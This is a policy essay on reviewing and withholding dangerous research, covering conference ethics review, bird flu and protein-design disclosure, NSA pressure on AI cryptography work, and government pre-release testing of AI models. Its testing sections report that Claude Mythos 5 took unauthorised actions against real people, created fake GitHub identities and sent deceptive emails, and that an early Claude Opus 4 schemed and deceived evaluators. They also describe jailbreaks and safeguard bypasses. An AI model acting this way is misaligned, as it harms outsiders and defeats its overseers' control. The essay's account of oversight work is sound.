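| Year and track | Papers submitted | Papers flagged | Conditionally accepted | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 with strong technical reviews | 7 | 4 |
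| 2021, main | 9,122 | 265 | 8 | 1 |
| 2021, datasets | — | 10 | — | 1, partly on ethical grounds |
| 2022, main | 10,411 | 419 or 362 | — | — |
| 2022, datasets | 447 | 81 or 112 | 4 recommended for this or rejection | — |
| 2023, main | 12,345 | 395 | — | — |
| 2023, datasets | 976 | 107 | — | — |

The outcomes for 2020 come from the blog Computational Complexity (2021). In 2020 the ethics reviewers saw only papers that had done well in technical review, which helps explain the high share of rejections. In 2021 the organisers sent them every flagged paper, including those likely to fail technical review. Bengio, Raji and colleagues write in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the aim was to educate authors, not to "police submissions". The organisers rejected one main-track paper because its authors could not have fixed the problems in time.

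There are two sets of figures for 2022. The larger main-track number comes from *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). The smaller one comes from the report NeurIPS published a year later, which does not explain the difference. The organisers do not appear to have published ethics figures for 2024 or 2025. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives the number of main-track submissions (21,575) but not the number of ethics flags.

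The flags are a crude way of finding dangerous papers. In 2021, 97% of flagged papers were flagged by only one reviewer, and when two committees considered the same papers, they mostly flagged different ones. Some reviewers flagged papers because the results were badly presented. Others missed papers on generating faces and on surveillance, which the organisers found only through a late keyword search. In 2022, at least 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track had no apparent ethical problem.

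A quick check by experienced people can remove many of these mistakes. In 2024, reviewers for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language processing, flagged 391 papers. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs looked through them and sent 75 for full review. The ethics committee recommended rejecting four.

### Does conference review come too late?

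By the time reviewers see a paper, its authors have usually collected the data, built the system and run most of the experiments. Many have also posted the paper online as a preprint (a version released before peer review). NeurIPS allows this and even supplies a template. Rejecting such a paper on ethical grounds keeps it out of the conference but doesn't remove the finding from the internet.

Even so, a conference has some power over authors while they wait for a decision. All eight papers that NeurIPS accepted on ethical conditions in 2021 made it into the conference. NAACL, a language-processing conference, accepted six of seven such papers that year and rejected the other, according to its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). Many of the requests at NeurIPS concerned what the paper said, but ethics reviewers also asked some authors to run more experiments, switch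 to a different dataset or restrict access to their code. Restricting access can still prevent harm if the authors have not already released everything.

Supporters of conference review reply that its main value is in changing how authors who receive criticism plan their next work. Nishi and colleagues came closest to testing this, using the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Between 2022 and 2026, ICLR reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions for ethical concerns, of which 1,857 were later rejected or withdrawn. The team searched for later public versions of these papers, found 446, and compared each with the original to see whether the concern had been addressed.

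In 217 cases the paper did not visibly change. In another 153 the authors had mainly reworded it, for example by adding a discussion of harms. Only 76, or 17%, had changed their methods or procedures, for example by obtaining consent, removing personal details or limiting access to data. The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Three authors agreed to interviews, and one said peer review was "mostly to filter out papers."

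The 17% probably understates how often authors respond to justified criticism, because some of the flags must have been mistaken. When two ethics reviewers read a flagged paper at NeurIPS in 2021, both saw no problem about 35% of the time. If the same share of ICLR's flags were wrong, and none of those papers changed, the rate among the rest would be about 26%. Nishi and colleagues also point out that they could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. But some of the 76 might have made the same changes without a flag, and the study has no comparison group of unflagged papers to show how many.

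The study also has a more basic weakness as a test of the supporters' reply. A resubmitted paper is the same project, with most of its data and experiments already complete, so changing it would take a lot of work. Authors might ignore a complaint about a finished dataset and still ask for consent when they build the next one. Finding out would require following authors into new projects, which none of these studies did.

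The other evidence is weaker. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford launched internal ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. That would be important, since internal reviewers can step in much earlier. But Bernstein and colleagues date Microsoft's research ethics programme to 2013, seven years before the first NeurIPS review, so the conference cannot have prompted all of these reviews. The NeurIPS organisers were also encouraged when the share of flagged papers in the datasets track fell from 25% in 2022 to 11% in 2023. The fall may reflect more careful authors or reviewers who were less inclined to flag papers. Over the same period, flags for discrimination and bias in the main track rose from 47 to 122.

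Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference they submit a paper to about any earlier ethics flag and how they responded to it. An independent ethics reviewer could then check whether the concern remained. This would stop authors from escaping a complaint by submitting the paper elsewhere, if all the big conferences took part and authors told the truth. It would not affect papers that authors left online without resubmitting.

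Their other main proposal is an early ethics submission, which authors would have to make before submitting a full paper. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes large AI companies, similarly urged research leaders to consider harmful consequences earlier in a project, and conferences to set up a separate review for risky papers. Early review would deal with the timing problem, but it would need far more reviewers. Giving each of the 21,575 main-track submissions to NeurIPS in 2025 one early review would have taken 4,315 ethics reviewers doing five each, whereas 396 people volunteered in 2023.

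## Holding back dangerous findings before publication

Conference reviewers often see a paper after its authors have posted it online. A finding is easier to contain before then, in the weeks or months when only its discoverers know about it. They can publish everything, leave out the dangerous details, share those details with a few people, or say nothing. Most discoverers make this choice on their own. That can go wrong even when every group is careful and well-meaning, because several groups may have the same finding, and it becomes public if any one of them publishes it.

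### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why labs that decide independently may publish too readily. Suppose several labs have made the same discovery, and each will publish only if it thinks the world would benefit. Each lab's estimate of the benefit contains some error. The lab that publishes is the one with the most optimistic estimate, and the most optimistic of several estimates is usually too high, even if no lab is biased. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

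If each of N labs has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful finding safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them judge it correctly is (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one publishes it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With five labs and a 10% error rate, that chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 20 labs, it is 88%.

A majority vote would do far better. At least three of the five labs would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. A vote also makes it unlikely that a safe finding would be blocked. If each lab has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the finding harmful, a majority would block it about 0.9% of the time.

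If every lab had a veto, a dangerous finding would be wrongly cleared only when all five labs were wrong at once, which happens once in 100,000 cases. But a single mistaken lab could then block a safe finding, and 41% of safe findings would stay unpublished. The same arithmetic applies to a watchdog that needs the consent of five committees or agencies.

These figures change if the labs tend to make the same mistakes. Labs that hire from the same universities and consult the same experts may overlook the same misuse. If their judgements always matched, the error rate would be 10% whether they acted alone, voted or had vetoes. Suppose they all reach the same judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. Compared with fully independent judgements, the chance that at least one lab publishes a harmful finding falls from 41% to 25%, but the chance that a majority approves it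 rises from 0.9% to 5%. A watchdog therefore gains little from adding members who think alike.

Voting can also be impractical, because a lab may not know who else has made the discovery, and asking around could reveal it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a lab in this position should allow for the possibility that others have already decided against publishing. In one version of their model, four labs should each publish only if the estimated benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero, whereas a lab acting alone would need only a positive estimate. Few people could quantify a real decision this way, but a lab should clearly be more cautious about publishing when others may have made the same discovery.

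A vote among only the researchers who made a discovery may lean towards publication, because it may exclude others who thought the work too dangerous to attempt. This is a good argument for reviewers from outside the group, who might also see findings from several labs and could tell each lab that others had the same finding.

The main objection is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Scientists have also made progress by defying their peers. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than their failures, and that modern science rewards originality so heavily that it may need more restraint than it once did. They offer no data on either point. The calculation shows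 that researchers acting alone publish too much if nothing else holds them back, but it doesn't measure how much other restraints already do so.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists tried collective judgement in the dispute over two bird flu papers that prompted the US selection rules of 2012. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each made a bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier sent a paper to *Science* in 2011, and Kawaoka sent one to *Nature*.

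The US government, which had funded both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, whether the journals should publish. In December 2011 the government announced that the board had unanimously advised publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce this. *Science* was willing to leave out the details, but only if the government found a way to give the full paper to scientists who needed it.

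In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva the next month, most participants, many of them flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

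The board had new information by then. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets infected through the air did not die, which made the virus seem less dangerous than the first version of the paper had suggested. Health officials also argued that they could watch for the same mutations in wild viruses. But Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted in the minority on Fouchier's paper, complained to the government that officials had chosen the speakers and agenda to produce that outcome. If he was right, the 18 votes were much weaker evidence than 18 independent judgements would have been, because the members had all heard the same one-sided case.

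The Dutch government then held that sending the paper to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology, for which Fouchier needed a licence. Fouchier objected that the work was basic research, which the European export rules exempt, but he applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the government had been entitled to require it. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 without settling whether scientists need a licence to publish.

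*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The pause in research, planned for 60 days, lasted about a year, until January 2013. Nobody has publicly linked either paper to an attack or an accident. That is weak evidence that the board was right to change its mind, since there would probably be no such link yet even if publication had created a small yearly chance of a pandemic.

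Redaction failed mainly because nobody could work out how to share the missing details. Someone would have had to decide which scientists qualified, check them, and keep the information secure for years. Countries with outbreaks had a strong claim to see it, and Fouchier's original virus came from one of them, Indonesia. American law made sharing harder because export controls could apply to unpublished details, and people could request government-held documents under freedom of information law. The WHO meeting concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly.

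Redaction also came late. By then, Fouchier had described the results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and reviewers and colleagues had received copies of both papers. A determined expert could have guessed much of the rest.

### Managed access for a paper on AI-designed proteins

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for the gene for a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. The software mostly looks for resemblance to known sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins on a computer. The tens of thousands of new versions had different sequences but might still work, and many got past the screening software. The team did not make any of the proteins.

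The researchers told the software's developers first and worked with them privately on a fix. The improved tools caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. *Science* published the paper only after this, in October 2025, without the most dangerous data and methods. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds these and gives access in tiers, with stricter conditions for more hazardous material. Applicants must say who they are and what they want the data for. The researchers also arranged money to keep the service going.

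This arrangement solved a problem that the biosecurity board had failed to solve, but the case was easier. Only a few companies and specialists needed the details, the authors wanted to restrict access, and the team could prepare it before most people had heard of the work. The 2011 board had to invent a system during a public dispute, for a virus that health officials in dozens of countries wanted to understand.

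Managed access also requires someone to judge applicants well. A vetted researcher could still pass the files on, and an overly strict gatekeeper would keep out honest scientists at little-known institutions. Anyone could still learn from the paper that AI could defeat the older screening software. A skilled team could try to repeat the work from that clue, but it would face better screening and have no ready-made designs.

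### GPT-2 and the problem of replication

OpenAI delayed publication in a different way, by releasing a model in stages. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in convincing prose. It published a small version with 124 million parameters but held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released intermediate versions in May and August and the largest in November, after watching for misuse and letting partners study the model.

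Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and the model was weak by today's standards. The company's own studies gave mixed results. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the version that was already public. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its software for detecting the largest model's writing was right about 95% of the time, but OpenAI considered that too low for a detector to work on its own.

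Other people had started copying the model within months. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had replicated the largest version and would release it, then decided not to after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version, which they estimated had cost about $50,000 in computing time. They argued that anyone who wanted to cause harm could do the same, since they had done it without a lab.

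OpenAI, Leahy and the Brown graduates each decided whether to release nearly the same model, so the one most willing to release it determined when it became public. OpenAI's delay gave researchers about six months to prepare before a comparable model appeared, and OpenAI gave up little by waiting because the model was not very useful. If a company held back something more valuable, far more people would try to copy it.

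### Cryptography review in 1981 and 2026

A government can try to hold back findings from several research groups at once. In the late 1970s university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods, and the NSA feared that this would help foreign governments hide their messages or learn how the United States broke codes. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, asked the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to find a compromise. In 1981 the council's Public Cryptography Study Group proposed that researchers send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the researchers could refuse.

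One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraints would damage research. In practice the NSA asked for changes to only a few of the papers it received. But an author's employer might have its own reasons to agree. When Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle in 1989, the agency asked the company not to publish the two ciphers it described. Xerox, which had large government contracts, complied. But the voluntary scheme could not stop a single person who disagreed. Someone who had received a copy for review passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

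The NSA has now returned to the subject because AI companies have become good at breaking codes. At first the companies published their findings. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), welcomed the timing because the world was already moving to new "post-quantum" algorithms, and it was better to find their flaws before everyone depended on them.

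Later discoveries did affect systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

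This resembles the unilateralist's curse, since at least two labs had dangerous findings and either could have published. The government knew about both, so it could coordinate them. On 2 December it told operators of classified systems to move to post-quantum algorithms faster, without revealing how the attacks worked.

The government also seems to have asked the labs to pause the research itself. Two unnamed sources say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them dates Anthropic's pause to October. VandeHei also reports the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) but could not establish whether every lab complied. The joint statement mentions no pause, and the NSA disputes the reports,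 according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

The sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering further rules. Researchers in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA might see any important discovery first. It is unclear whether the rules would be legally binding or who would enforce them. They would go much further than the 1981 scheme, under which researchers could study whatever they liked and ignore the agency's comments.

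Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the need for care over disclosure but argues that this is no reason to slow discovery (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed. No one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few labs. Goldwasser discloses in the essay that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such a company would make the same argument.

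The best reply is that an unpublished discovery can still leak. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. Nobody can steal an attack from a lab that hasn't found it. This argument supports a short pause while a lab improves its security, but it is much weaker as a case for a long one, because rivals can do the research themselves. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead.

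Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the government was right to take charge of deciding who sees such work. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for a technology policy think tank, Castro (2026) objects that consumers, businesses and the government itself would be more exposed if researchers could not look for weaknesses. The NSA is also an awkward choice to review this work because it both protects American communications and breaks other people's codes. An agency that sees a weakness first may be tempted to use it before anyone repairs it.

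Restrictions already affect people outside the labs. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), the cryptographer Paul Grubbs describes new limits on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Customers, including those Anthropic has vetted for security work, may no longer use it to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The company admits that the safeguards may block legitimate research, including some number theory, but expects them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. That percentage is a poor measure of the burden on cryptographers, since almost everyone else uses the models for something unrelated.

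Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that big companies will negotiate exceptions while academics and small firms lose a tool they need to design replacements. An exception for vetted researchers, as with the protein data, would address part of this. But if the companies or the NSA did the vetting, they would have a say in who could work at the forefront of the field, which is a good reason to have someone else do it.

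### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

All these disputes stem from a disagreement about who would make better use of the information. The case for openness is strongest in computer security. If a researcher announces a flaw in a browser, criminals may exploit it, but the maker can send most users a fix within days. The threat of publication also pushes companies to act on warnings they might otherwise ignore.

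Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against applying this reasoning to AI research in general. They ask whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. They also ask how many defenders would work on a solution if they knew of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread. Openness tends to be the better policy for software flaws because repairs are easy and quick to distribute, but addressing many harms from AI would require changes to institutions or human behaviour, which take far longer.

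The benefit of withholding a finding depends heavily on what attackers would discover for themselves, as a made-up example shows. Suppose defenders will replace a vulnerable system in 24 months if nobody tells them about a weakness, 12 months if researchers warn them privately, and 6 months if researchers publish everything. Publication also gives attackers the method immediately. The table shows how many months attackers could use the method before defenders replaced the system.

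| Attackers would find the weakness after | Researchers say nothing | Researchers warn defenders privately | Researchers publish everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 9 months | 15 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 30 months | None | None | 6 months |

Publication is best if attackers are about to make the discovery anyway. A private warning is best if they are somewhat further behind. If they are very far behind, publishing creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. Researchers seldom know how close attackers are, but when a second lab finds the same thing, as happened with the cryptographic weaknesses, it suggests that others may not be far behind.

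The table is also based on the assumption that full publication makes defenders move faster than a warning does, which may not be true in cryptography. Replacements for the vulnerable algorithms already exist, and organisations can install them without knowing how to carry out the attack. After the findings, Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods might not speed up anyone else by much, and it would not protect messages that spies have already recorded and could decrypt later.

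But a vague warning can also do harm. The announcement of 2 December did not identify the affected algorithms, and Reuters reported a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which relies on cryptography. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian complains that the experts who could have explained the situation were staying quiet. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. They could at least tell the public which systems to replace first. The secret was leaking anyway. Grubbs notes that by 7 December *The New York Times* had identified elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures much of the traffic on the web, as an area of concern.

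Defenders had less to gain from the details of the bird flu research. Health officials could check poultry samples for the mutations, but nobody could quickly protect the world's population, because a vaccine takes months to make and longer to distribute. The scientists who would make one could have worked from restricted data if anyone had built a way to share it.

The same reasoning weakens the defence of the Stanford photograph study. Kosinski and Wang said that gay people deserved a warning. A warning may lead some of them to remove their pictures from dating sites, but they cannot change their faces or recall photographs that a government has already collected. Kosinski and Wang could have warned them by saying that such software existed, without describing how to build it.

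## Testing and approving AI models before release

An AI model is easier to judge before release than a dangerous paper, because outsiders can try to misuse the model, whereas a paper's reviewers have to guess what readers would do with it. Two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), specialise in this testing, but neither has the power to approve or refuse a release.

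### How outsiders test a model

Both bodies get access to models for testing through voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency NIST, developers often provide a version with its safeguards weakened or removed. Testing that version shows what criminals could do if they got past the safeguards. Testers ideally want the finished version too, to see how hard getting past them would be.

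Some tests measure how much a model helps people. UK AISI gives novices or computer science undergraduates a model and checks whether they get better at potentially harmful tasks. In other tests the model works alone, for example to break into a simulated computer network. Testers also look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to do things its developer has tried to block. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, works for a wide range of harmful requests.

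AISI's director writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 (Beaumont, 2025). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models not yet released. These totals are hard to compare because one is a count of models and the other a count of evaluations. Both bodies also test models already on the market, so neither total shows how many models they tested before release.

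Testing has risks of its own. In one AISI exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and its internet access on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Nolan reports that models in AISI's tests created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default. A watchdog that asks for models without safeguards needs to be very good at containing them.

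The testers report their results to the developer and to their own government. The developer then decides whether to fix the problems, delay the launch or go ahead anyway. AISI says its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

The public usually learns about the tests last, if at all. Developers often summarise outside testing in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks that they publish at launch. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the institute shared its results mainly with officials and companies for its first two years. When the UK government published an overview in December 2025, it acknowledged that testers could get around the safeguards of every system they tested in some way. The useful information is therefore how much time and skill a bypass took, and whether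 the developer fixed it before launch. Outsiders can seldom find this out for a particular model.

### The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409

Under the US executive order of June 2026, which also set up the classified threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, developers may offer the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners". These organisations get the model early, and the government can help choose them. The Federal Register text sets this period before the release to partners, not before public release as news reports often say, so the public might wait longer than 30 days.

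An earlier draft may have gone much further. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* says President Trump declined on 21 May to sign a version with a compulsory 90-day review. But an editor's note in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) says the final text is nearly identical to a leaked draft that Politico published on 22 May. If both accounts are right, the 90-day review must have been in a version older than the leaked one.

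The final order rules out using its testing section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Other licensing remains possible, because the clause applies only to that section and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used such a power to demand a licence for two AI models.

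The White House finished the detailed framework in August and kept it private, so most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on it. Nolan reports that it covers state-of-the-art closed models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters, if they present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and it is then kept in a high-security environment where even the company's own staff have limited access.

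Testing a nearly finished model lets officials examine roughly what customers will get. But by then the developer has done almost all the training. If testers find that the model is dangerously good at hacking, the developer has time within 30 days to add a filter or restrict who may use it, but probably not to retrain it.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, in *'Baffling'*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, sees "a de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work publicly. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish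 the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

These critics want different things, but publishing the testing procedure would help all of them. Even if the test questions stay secret, the government has little reason to hide the timetable, the officials in charge or what happens when a model does badly. Without those details, a company that gets an unwelcome result can't tell whether it was treated the same as its rivals.

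### What California and the European Union require

California requires large AI developers to disclose their use of outside testing, but does not require the testing itself. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that covers their approach to using outside assessors, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved when they launch a model. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

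*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law's general approach, which lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad methods, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The approach is a reasonable way to learn, but it depends on someone checking what companies disclose, and the guide says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

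The European Union goes further on paper. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, including by simulating attacks, but does not require outside testers. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign promise to have qualified independent evaluators test each model for each of the most serious risks, and to send the European Commission's AI Office a report by the time of launch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

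The promise has two exceptions. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been fully assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. A public call lasting 20 working days counts as a suitable search. Both exceptions are sensible, since repeating every test on a minor update would be wasteful. But the developer makes the first judgement about similarity, and qualified evaluators are scarce. The AI Office receives the report, but the developer doesn't need its approval to launch, though under the Act the Commission can later fine the developer or restrict the model.

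Outside assessment may also spread by agreement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 six large companies, including Meta, accepted a White House accord on independent audits.

### When outsiders have changed a release

The table lists the clearest cases in which outside findings or government pressure delayed, limited or changed the release of an AI system.

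| System | Who intervened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks and added age checks and privacy options |
| Google's Bard in the EU, 2023 | Ireland's data protection regulator | Google postponed the launch by about a month |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo Research, a testing organisation | Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it |
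| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Anthropic withdrew the model for 19 days and added a filter |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Anthropic withdrew the model for 14 days, then restored it for selected US organisations |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Two White House offices | OpenAI limited access to a small group for 13 days |

Apollo's review of Claude Opus 4 is the best example of testing working as intended. Anthropic's system card for the model (2025) reports that an early version schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside the company. By Anthropic's account, further training largely fixed the problem. Apollo had no power to stop the launch, but its advice came early enough for Anthropic to change the model itself. That would be much harder under an approval process that accepts only nearly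 finished models.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 was less orderly. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. The US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

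Then the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

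Anthropic also disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order removed a widely used product but left attackers with the same abilities. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. The government had not made the order public when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it, so outsiders had mainly the company's side of the technical argument.

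Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, found them extraordinarily strong. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after its review. Fable returned the next day. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which is a small error each time but affects a very large number of users.

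The legal basis for the order is uncertain. The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which usually cover goods, software and technical information leaving the country. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had that power already. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

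Within two weeks, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model in advance. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview on 26 June. According to Quartz (2026), there were 20 partners, and Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Publicly, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, and adds that such a process should not become the long-term default.

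CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to everyone on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). The executive order does not require permission, as the official said, but OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction because the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw two models.

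Nobody has published what the extra tests of GPT-5.6 found. The tests may have led to important fixes, or only confirmed what OpenAI already knew while keeping a useful tool from people who defend computer systems. Without the findings, it is impossible to tell whether the delay was worthwhile.

Testing more often leads developers to change a model's safeguards than its launch date. Beaumont writes that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day of receiving the report. Voluntary testing probably does the most good by finding such flaws, since developers want to fix them anyway and lose little by doing so.

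Companies also hold models back on their own initiative. According to The Information, Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model only to selected partners in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. These decisions show that developers sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety, but they didn't result from outside oversight, and companies can't be relied on to do the same when a competitor is about to launch.

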